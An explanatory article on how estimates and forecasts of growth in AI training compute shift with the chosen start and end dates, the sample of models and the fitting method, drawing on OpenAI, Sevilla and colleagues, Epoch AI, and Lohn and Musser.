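# How forecasts of AI growth depend on the time window and the data chosen

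## What is a growth rate in AI, and how is it turned into a forecast?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from a growth rate. Developers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of examples. The amount of calculation used to train leading models has risen steeply since about 2010, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Researchers therefore measure how fast that amount has grown, and forecasters extend the rate to guess how large the models of 2028 or 2030 will be. They do the same for other quantities, such as companies' spending on computing or the number of AI chips in the world.

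Published growth rates vary considerably. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, lists the computation used for the largest language models as growing 5x a year as of November 2026, meaning that it multiplies by five every twelve months. Training costs grow 3.5x a year, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter 2.5x, and chip performance per dollar 1.49x. Rates also differ between companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares Anthropic's 4x with 3x for OpenAI.

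Small differences between annual growth rates compound into large differences between forecasts. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) recommended "4-5x/year" as a baseline for expectations about the future. Over five years, growth of 4x per year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, while growth of 5x per year multiplies it by 3,125. After ten years, the two results differ by a factor of about nine.

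Companies that order chips years ahead also have to extrapolate from a growth rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* gives Amodei's account of the problem in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue had been growing roughly 10x a year and stood at an annualised $14 billion. Amodei argued that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought computing power on the assumption of 10x growth and got 5x. Over two years, $14 billion would grow to $1.4 trillion at 10x a year, but only $350 billion at 5x.

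### Units and conversions

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. It usually covers only the final training run, which excludes abandoned experiments and the later work of answering users' questions. Alongside its estimate of growth since 2010, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) at 5 × 10²⁶. Differences this large are easier to express in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more.

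The growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, written "4x a year". The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double at a constant growth factor. Some papers give orders of magnitude a year instead. All of these express the same pace, and they convert as follows:

growth factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log(growth factor)

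orders of magnitude a year = log₁₀(growth factor)

Growth over several years is the annual growth factor raised to the power of the number of years. The table shows this calculation for three published doubling times. The 3.4-month figure comes from a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. The other two come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which reports 5.7 months for most of the milestone systems of 2010 to 2022 and about 10 months for a small group of very large ones.

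| Doubling time | Growth factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x a year | 1.06 | about 205,000x |
| 5.7 months | 4.3x a year | 0.63 | about 1,470x |
| 10 months | 2.3x a year | 0.36 | 64x |

After one year the top row is five times ahead of the bottom row. After five years it is about 3,200 times ahead.

A one-month change in doubling time affects annual growth more when the doubling time is short. Shortening a 10-month doubling time by one month raises growth from 2.3x to 2.5x a year, whereas shortening a 3.4-month doubling time by one month raises it from 11.5x to 32x. Rounding also affects the results. Sevilla and colleagues report their 5.7-month trend as 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which converts back to 4.0x a year instead of 4.3x. Over five years, this rounding reduces total growth from 1,470x to 1,000x.

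### Where the compute figures come from

Some developers publish their training compute, but many keep it secret, and researchers then have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its model database, describes two main ways to do this.

One is to count the operations. Running one training example through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the example, the computer then works backwards through the model, which costs twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six FLOP per parameter per example:

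training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, an example here is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

The other way works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

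Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a V100 chip, spread over many chips. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed. The total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if utilisation is assumed to be 30 percent, and 1.35 × 10²² FLOP if it is assumed to be 50 percent.

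The two methods agree well when full information is available. OpenAI tried both on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose developers had published its design, data and training time on two graphics cards. Each method gave roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, with a difference of about 7 percent. Much less information is available about recent commercial models. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4 on second-hand reports about hardware and training time, and it may infer compute from a model's benchmark scores when even such reports are missing. Its 90 percent error bands range from a factor of 3 for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative estimates. Outside estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's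 *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report.

### Fitting a line and extending it

Two models are enough to calculate a crude growth rate. Compute rose about 1,600-fold in the 5.1 years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and taking the 5.1th root gives about 4.2x a year. But the result depends heavily on which two models are chosen. Replacing Grok 4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lowers the rate to 2.7x a year.

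Researchers therefore prefer to use every model in a dataset, usually through a log-linear fit, which is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the quantity over time. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the exponent when the number is written as a power of ten. If a quantity grows 4x a year, its curve on an ordinary chart gets steeper over time, but its logarithm rises by about 0.6 every year and so follows a straight line. The slope of that line is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year.

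Take five invented models, one released on 1 January of each year:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm | Fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 23.0 | 23.1 | −0.1 |
| 2021 | 7.9 × 10²³ | 23.9 | 23.7 | +0.2 |
| 2022 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 24.1 | 24.3 | −0.2 |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 25.1 | 24.9 | +0.2 |
| 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25.4 | 25.5 | −0.1 |

The standard method, least squares, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. To find its slope by hand:

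1. Write down each year's distance from the middle year: −2, −1, 0, 1, 2.
2. Multiply each distance by that year's logarithm and add up the results. The total is 6.0.
3. Divide by the sum of the squared distances, which is 10. The slope is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year.
4. Raise ten to the power 0.60. The growth factor is 4.0x a year, a doubling time of six months.

The line goes through the average of the five logarithms, 24.3, at the middle year, and that fixes its height.

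A forecast continues the line. The line is at 25.5 in January 2024, and five more years add 5 × 0.60 = 3.0, so the forecast for January 2029 is 10^28.5, or about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The line can also be used to forecast when compute will reach a given level, such as 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028.

Some forecasters start from a real model instead of the trend line, so any gap between that model and the line carries into the forecast. The 2023 model in the table lies 0.2 above the line, which makes every projection from it 1.6 times higher. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI started from GPT-3. Growth of 4x a year from there implied a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, while growth of 5x implied 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates for the models released on those dates, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The projections are close to these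 estimates, but this was a weak test because the data behind the 4x and 5x rates already included both models. With only the data from before GPT-3, the group would have had to choose a rate between about 3x and 7x.

### What a confidence interval covers

Studies usually report a confidence interval with the slope. For the five invented models, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.44 to 0.76 orders of magnitude a year, or from 2.8x to 5.8x. The calculation assumes that growth follows a straight line on the logarithmic scale and that individual models land above or below the line by chance. If the same process were repeated many times, it would produce different points and a slightly different slope each time, and intervals calculated this way would contain the true slope nine times out of ten. More models, a longer period or less scatter make the interval narrower. Some researchers calculate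 it from a formula for the slope's standard error. Others use the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many random samples from the list of models, refits the line to each and records how much the slope varies.

Even this limited uncertainty becomes large in a forecast. A fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, here January 2022, so an error of 0.16 orders of magnitude a year grows to 1.1 over the seven years to January 2029. The forecast of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for that date then ranges from about 2 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹. The date for reaching 10²⁸ FLOP could be anywhere from late 2026 to the middle of 2030.

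Real datasets have more points and tighter intervals. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models released since 2010 (those that are highly cited, set a record, matter historically or are widely used). It found that compute grew 4.7x a year, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3x to 5.2x. The headline on the same page gives 4.4x, and over five years the two rates would produce forecasts about 40 percent apart. The interval applies to the average pace, not to the next model's compute. Release date accounts for only 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. In the summer of 2025, for example, Grok 4 and OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b came out within a month of each other but differed about 900-fold in compute.

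The interval is also calculated on the assumption that the sample, the period and the straight-line fit are appropriate. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1x a year for notable models, with an interval from 3.7x to 4.6x. For frontier models, the ten largest by training compute at any time, it found 5.3x, with an interval from 4.9x to 5.7x. Both samples came from the same database and covered the same years, 2010 to May 2024, yet the intervals do not overlap. Neither fit is mistaken, but each interval reflects only the scatter within its own sample, not the possibility that a forecaster needed the other one. The intervals also don't account for a badly chosen period or a straight line fitted to a trend that bends. They account for only some errors in the compute estimates. Random errors add scatter and widen the interval, but if estimates for recent models are consistently too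 high, they push up both the estimated growth rate and its interval.

The interval also cannot account for a change that has yet to happen. If growth in the invented example had fallen to 2x a year from January 2024 on, compute in January 2029 would be about 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is below the bottom of the forecast range, even though the fit described 2020 to 2024 well. When OpenAI published its own trend in 2018, it warned that past trends are not enough to predict how long growth will continue.

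### The choices behind a rate

Anyone who calculates a growth rate must first choose a window, a sample and a type of curve. The window is the span from the first to the last date in the data, and it determines which past the forecast extends. The sample may include every notable model or only those at the frontier. The curve can be a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a line with a break where growth changes pace, or one that bends continuously.

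The last choice is what to measure. Training compute describes single models, and a forecaster may care more about money or chips. For chips, the growth rate depends on whether one counts a flow or a stock. A flow is an amount per period, such as the computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter, which has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A stock is the amount that exists at one moment, such as the computing power of all installed AI chips, which has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The growth rate also depends on the unit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured how much work chips can do in running AI agents and found that this capacity grew 4.6x in a year when raw computing capacity grew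 2.6x.

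## How much does the answer depend on the start and end dates?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published doubling times for training compute that ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years. They used similar methods to estimate the compute of well-known models, and their datasets overlapped. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their start and end dates.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and Compute* in May 2018. They fitted a line to 15 systems, starting with AlexNet in September 2012. The last were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind presented in late 2017, though people usually give the period as 2012 to 2018. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI summarised the trend as roughly 10x a year and thought it could last several more years, because the largest training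 runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

In 2019, Girish Sastry and other OpenAI researchers added ten older results to the record, the earliest from 1959. Compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation about how quickly the number of transistors on a chip doubles. OpenAI aimed to get the older estimates right to within a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two to three for the later systems. Errors of that size are far too small to explain the difference in growth between the two periods.

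In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov (2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half years. Returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

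Sevilla and colleagues then assembled 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and divided them into three trends. The first ran until about 2010, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to take over. Most later models followed a second, much faster trend. From late 2015, a few very large models from big companies formed a third trend, which started 100 to 1,000 times higher than the second but grew more slowly.

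| Published | Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | September 2012 to late 2017 | 15 | 3.4 months | – |
| 2019 | 1959 to 2012 | 10 | about 2 years | – |
| 2021 | 2018 to 2020 | 7 added | more than 2 years | – |
| 2022 | 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2022 | 2010 to 2022, ordinary models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| 2022 | September 2015 to 2022, very large models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

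### How a whole period can be slower than both its halves

Sevilla and colleagues tried to find out why their result differed from OpenAI's by first repeating their analysis over OpenAI's window, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. Their dataset had 31 models in that window, twice as many as OpenAI's, and gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. The larger sample therefore made little difference. When they extended the window to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

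They also fitted the added years separately, with a puzzling result:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²¹ |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²³ |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² |

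Growth over the whole period can appear slower than growth in either part because each part has its own line, and the second line need not start where the first ends. The first line ends at 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts in the same month at 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 20 times lower. Similarly, a quantity that grows 100-fold, falls to a tenth and then grows 100-fold again has grown 1,000-fold overall, rather than the 10,000-fold it would have grown without the fall.

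The same arithmetic works on the real figures. The two lines climb 5.0 and 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the drop between them takes away 1.3. That leaves 7.0 orders of magnitude over 9.4 years, a doubling time of about 4.9 months, which is longer than for either part. The single fitted line is flatter still because least squares fits it to all 93 models instead of connecting the two ends. It starts eight times higher than the first part's line and ends slightly lower than the second's.

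The 20-fold drop between the lines in December 2017 reflects which models fall in each period, not a sudden cut in developers' training compute. DeepMind's huge Go programs came near the end of the first period and raised the line there, while the second period has many models of ordinary size. The models also scatter widely around the lines, which account for only 48 percent of the variation in the first period and 36 percent in the second. Any doubling time between 4.9 and 6.2 months lies inside all three intervals, so these figures alone cannot rule out a steady pace throughout.

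Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first is that a single trend slowed after 2017, from a doubling time of about four months to about five. OpenAI's rate would then have been right for its period but soon out of date. The second is that very large models split off from the rest in late 2015. OpenAI's trend line would then have started with ordinary models and ended with exceptionally large ones, so its growth rate would have included the jump between the two groups.

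They prefer the second reading, although they say they are not confident in the division between the groups. One reason is that ordinary models doubled at much the same pace before and after December 2017, every 4.5 months and then every 4.2. Another is that outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, far more than earlier spending would have suggested. They also point out that a single trend failed to predict what Lyzhov found after 2017.

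This reading explains only part of the puzzle, which also appears among the ordinary models alone. Their doubling time is 5.7 months over the whole period, but 4.5 and 4.2 months in its two parts. Their fitted line drops from 10²⁰ FLOP to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP where the two parts meet, so taking out the very large models shrinks the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of five.

A forecaster in 2022 would have had to choose between the two readings. If all models followed a single trend, with compute by then doubling every 4.5 months, compute would grow about 10,000-fold in five years. If the largest models followed a separate trend, with compute doubling every 10 months, their compute would grow 64-fold over the same period.

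### Models at the edge of the window

A model has more influence on a fitted line when its release date is far from the middle of the window. Statisticians call this leverage. If the 2024 model in the least-squares example, which uses five invented models, had used ten times as much compute, the slope would have risen from 0.60 to 0.80 orders of magnitude a year, and annual growth from 4.0x to 6.3x. The same change to the 2020 model would have lowered growth to 2.5x. For the 2022 model, it would have raised the whole line without changing the slope.

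Two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, can make growth in AI training compute look faster or slower depending on the window. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* describes them as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. The next model of similar size, Google's chatbot Meena, came out in 2020. The two Go programs make growth look steeper in a window that ends in 2018, because they fall near its end, and flatter in a window that starts in 2015 or 2016, because they fall in its first half.

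The effect is clearest among the very large models in Sevilla and colleagues' dataset. From September 2015 to December 2017, their compute doubled every 3.0 months (interval 2.1 to 3.5). Extending the end date to February 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 10.7 months (interval 7.8 to 27.2), which lowers the estimated annual growth from 16x to 2.2x. The first fit uses only seven models, and its narrow interval did not indicate how soon the rate would change.

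Epoch AI ran into the same problem in its 2024 study of frontier models. It fitted two line segments that meet at a bend around the start of 2018. Growth after the bend was 3.3x a year with the two Go programs in the data and 4.2x without them. Both programs came out in 2017, just before the bend, so including them raises the point where the segments meet and flattens the second segment. They don't change the study's overall figure of 5.3x, because 2017 is near the middle of its window.

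Leaving out the two programs can also change which other models are included in a fit. Sevilla and colleagues tried fitting only the models that had set a new record for compute. AlphaGo Zero's record stood for years, so several later models counted as record-setters only when the two programs were excluded. Excluding them raised the number of record-setters between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine. The doubling time fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months according to the paper's table, but the paper's text gives it as a year with the programs included.

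These programs may not have been as large as first estimated. Epoch AI noted in its 2024 study that most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, so the total depends heavily on whether the simulations are counted. In its newer list of models since 2010, Epoch AI gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/300 of the older estimate, and AlphaGo Master even less, perhaps because it counted the simulated games differently. On the new figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 300,000 times.

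Lyzhov's stall also largely disappears. The largest model on the new list before 2018 is GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Less than four years later, GPT-3 took 47 times as much compute, a doubling time of about eight months.

Moving the start or end date doesn't always change the estimate much. Researchers often date the start of deep learning to AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues argue for 2010, when training on graphics chips was already common and several deep networks had achieved competitive results. Across their full set of models, training compute doubled every 5.6 months (interval 5.0 to 6.2) with a 2010 start and every 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) with a 2012 start. The later start removes only seven of 98 models, and compute did not jump between 2010 and 2012. Epoch AI later tried start years from 2017 to 2019 in a study of what drives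 compute growth at the frontier, and the results were very similar.

### Extending the 2018 rate to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023, five years after *AI and Compute*, and allows a simple test of its growth rate. Suppose that a forecaster starts from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and assumes that the compute of the largest model grows 10x a year:

1. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, on the older estimate, took 1.5 times less, or about 2.1 × 10²³.
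2. The time from October 2017 to March 2023 is 5.4 years, and growth of 10x a year over 5.4 years comes to about 250,000-fold.
3. The forecast for March 2023 is therefore about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The forecast of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is about 2,500 times higher than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the exact 3.4-month doubling time instead of the rounded 10x a year would make the forecast about 5,500 times too high. Epoch AI gives speculative estimates like this one a 31-fold error band, and even if GPT-4's compute were at the top of that band, the 5 × 10²⁸ forecast would be about 80 times too high.

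The same calculation with the 10-month doubling time for very large models gives 90-fold growth and a forecast of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 10 percent of the estimate for GPT-4. But nobody could have used that rate in 2017, because Sevilla and colleagues published it in 2022, from data that included the four years after AlphaGo Zero.

The close match is also partly luck, since it depends on the older estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The table shows both calculations repeated with the newer estimate, and with GNMT, the largest model of the time on the newer list.

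| Starting point | Growth | Forecast for March 2023 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, older estimate | 10x a year | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2,500 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero, older estimate | doubling every 10 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 10 percent too low |
| AlphaGo Zero, newer estimate | 10x a year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 8 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero, newer estimate | doubling every 10 months | 5.8 × 10²² | 360 times too low |
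| GNMT | 10x a year | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 900 times too high |
| GNMT | doubling every 10 months | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 15 times too low |

The 10x rate gives forecasts that are too high from every starting point, and hundreds or thousands of times too high when the forecaster starts from what counted as the largest model. The 10-month doubling time is less accurate than its first result suggests.

It would not have worked well in 2022 either. The fitted line for very large models stood at 8 × 10²³ FLOP early that year. Another 13 months of growth at a 10-month doubling time would have brought it to 2 × 10²⁴, about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The line falls short partly because GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as any earlier model on Epoch AI's list. Compute also grew faster than the 2022 figure implied. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020,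 with a 90 percent interval from 4x to 6x. That is a doubling time of about five months, half as long as Sevilla and colleagues found for very large models of all kinds.

### Using the 3.4-month rate to argue that it could not last

An implausible extrapolation can still be a useful argument that a trend must end. Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month doubling time to see when that growth would become unaffordable. Their report, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has the same title as OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute*.

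They started from the price of renting Google's AI chips, assuming that the chips ran at full speed and that prices stayed constant. By the end of 2021, the trend line called for a model with about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost over $450 million to train. The cost would then pass that of several famous projects:

- the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022
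- the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023
- a year of the Apollo programme at its share of today's economy (about $450 billion) in October 2024
- the entire US economy in June 2026.

Cheaper computing would have delayed the last date only slightly. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Chips would run out even earlier, since by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If the estimate of the number of chips was ten times too low, this would happen only about 11 months later, because the doubling time is 3.4 months. Even large errors in prices and chip counts would therefore barely change the conclusion.

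Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used only about a fifth of the compute that their trend line predicted for its release date. They still described the 3.4-month trend as continuing mostly uninterrupted up to GPT-3, less than a year after Lyzhov had found that it ended in 2018. The two accounts measure growth from different starting points. On the older estimate, AlphaGo Zero used roughly 70 times the compute predicted by Lohn and Musser's line, so growth from that model to GPT-3 appears to stall. Measured against a line that starts in 2012, GPT-3 was only about eight months late.

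They were right that the trend would break. Their line, extended to March 2023, reaches 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 80 times the estimate for GPT-4. No model on Epoch AI's list passed the line's end-of-2021 level until xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025.

But Lohn and Musser also concluded more broadly that future progress would depend more on better algorithms and less on additional compute, and they advised governments to prioritize talent over computing power. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what comes after the 3.4-month trend, which their calculation could not show. If compute had instead doubled every 10 months, from the same starting cost in 2020 and at constant prices, the cost of training one model would have matched US GDP in about 2038 rather than 2026. If compute had grown 5x a year, the date would have been 2029.

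## How much does it depend on which models are counted?

The choice of models can change a growth rate as much as the choice of dates can. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI applied several selection rules to one database and got growth rates for training compute from 3.7x to 10.9x a year. Over five years, the lowest rate multiplies compute by about 700 and the highest by about 150,000.

The last column of the table tests each rate by extending it from December 2023 to July 2025. The starting point is Gemini Ultra, the largest known model at the time of the study, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

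| Models counted | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models well above the average of their time (older rule) | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 6.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Ten largest models of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |
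| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | five models | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

Forecasts based on the four lowest growth rates come within a factor of 1.5 of Grok 4's training compute, while those based on the two highest are about four times too high. But the test depends heavily on one company, xAI. Without its models, the largest model on Epoch AI's list in July 2025 would have been OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the lowest forecast would have been 1.9 times too high.

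### From all notable models to the ten largest

Epoch AI's criteria for notability, such as more than 1,000 citations or wide use, do not include size. Its current list of notable models from 2023 includes both PeptideBERT, a small biology model, and GPT-4, which took about 400 million times as much compute.

Notable models are so scattered around the trend that it takes a long period to show. Epoch AI's cross-validation results imply that a typical notable model misses the fitted line by a factor of about 65, compared with about 7 for a typical model in the top ten. When Epoch fitted only the notable models released after February 2022, it estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x, which is too wide to be of much use to a forecaster.

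Training compute grew 5.3x a year for the top ten models and 4.1x a year for all notable models, so the largest models pulled away from the rest. From 2010 to May 2024, this difference widens the gap between the two trend lines about 40-fold. The top-ten rate is therefore better for forecasting the size of the biggest training runs, while the rate for all notable models describes the field as a whole.

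Epoch AI previously counted a model as large if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models from the same two-year period. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, that is roughly the top 22 percent. On the same data, the older rule gives growth of 3.7x a year, lower even than the rate for all notable models.

A likely reason for the low rate is that the older rule takes a share of the models rather than a fixed number. Epoch AI's current list has 8 models from 2012 and 64 from 2023, so 22 percent is about 2 models in 2012 and 14 in 2023. As the database grows, the rule includes models further from the top, and the line through them flattens. Adding small models to the database also moves the average, which can change whether a large model qualifies. Epoch AI switched to the top-ten rule partly because it is less sensitive to outliers and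 to models with little compute.

The choice of ten models is arbitrary, but it barely affects the growth rate. Epoch AI repeated the fit for every number from 5 to 20, and the rate stayed between 5.15x (for the top 11) and 5.44x (for the top 17). Counting more models adds somewhat smaller ones at every date, which lowers the trend line without changing its slope much. The highest and lowest rates give five-year forecasts about 30 percent apart. The kind of rule matters far more than the number of models counted, since switching from the top ten to the older rule changes a five-year forecast sixfold.

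### Why record-setting models are a fragile sample

The strictest definition of the frontier includes only models that set a new record for compute. Andrew Lohn used a similar definition in a 2023 analysis of Epoch AI's data, counting models within 10 percent of the previous record. But a single model can keep later ones out of the sample, as the two AlphaGo programs of 2017 did.

A less famous case is Google's FLAN 137B, from September 2021, which Epoch AI currently lists at an estimated 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next large model, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, came out a month later with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so it set no record, and neither did Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI had called Megatron-Turing NLG a record-breaking system. The estimate for FLAN may be too high. Google built FLAN on a model from its LaMDA family, and the same list gives LaMDA,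 which has the same number of parameters, less than a fifth of FLAN's compute. If FLAN's true figure is close to LaMDA's, the error has removed Megatron-Turing NLG and ERNIE 3.0 Titan from the record series.

Release timing can determine just as arbitrarily whether a model sets a record. GPT-4.5 took more compute than any earlier OpenAI model on the list, but it set no record because xAI's Grok 3 had appeared ten days before with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The only record-setters on the list after Gemini Ultra are Grok 3 and Grok 4, so a record-based trend for 2024 and 2025 would describe only xAI's models. Under the top-ten rule, GPT-4.5 qualifies easily and an error in one estimate affects at most one place in ten.

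### Language models were catching up

The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, more than twice as fast as that of notable models in general. Epoch AI started this series with the publication of the Transformer, the network design behind most later language models, because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier language models.

Most language models of that time were small. On the current list, the largest from the second half of 2017 is ConvS2S, a Facebook translation system that used 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An image-recognition model from the same month used 15 times as much. Less than three years later, GPT-3 was the largest model of any kind.

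Compute grew about 21x a year from ConvS2S to GPT-3, and about 8x a year from the image model to GPT-3. The first rate is higher because language models were catching up with the frontier. Closing a 15-fold gap in under three years multiplied their annual growth by about 2.6, and this extra growth stops once the gap has closed. Extending the 9.5x rate into the future means assuming that language models can keep catching up, even though they are now the frontier themselves.

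Over the whole period, the ten largest language models grew 10.0x a year, as fast as language models in general. The rate falls only when the later years are fitted separately. Epoch AI found that growth slowed around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, and averaged 5.0x a year from then on. The date is uncertain (the interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021), and so is the later rate, which Epoch AI thought could be as high as 7x. Even at 7x a year, the result after five years would be 4.6 times smaller than at 9.5x.

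On the current list, the largest model before 2018 is GNMT, a translation system that Google released nine months before the series begins. GNMT is a language model, so at least one language model had already reached the frontier, although language models as a group started far below it.

### Five GPT models

OpenAI's flagship GPT models went through the same catch-up even faster. On the current figures, compute grew about 17,000-fold in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3, or roughly 130x a year. It then grew 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and only 3.2x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate of 10.9x a year, based on five flagship models, averages the first two of these periods. Epoch AI noted that a slowing trend would fit better. Five models are also too few for a precise estimate, and the interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

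OpenAI decides which models get a new number in this series, and it tends to give one after a large jump in size or ability. The series is tempting to use because its models are famous and consecutively numbered, but Epoch AI considered a broader set of OpenAI's models more representative. That set included each model that was among the company's ten largest at release, and Epoch AI found growth of 5.3x a year, with an interval from 2.5x to 10.2x. The same rule gave 4.9x for Google DeepMind and 7.1x for Meta.

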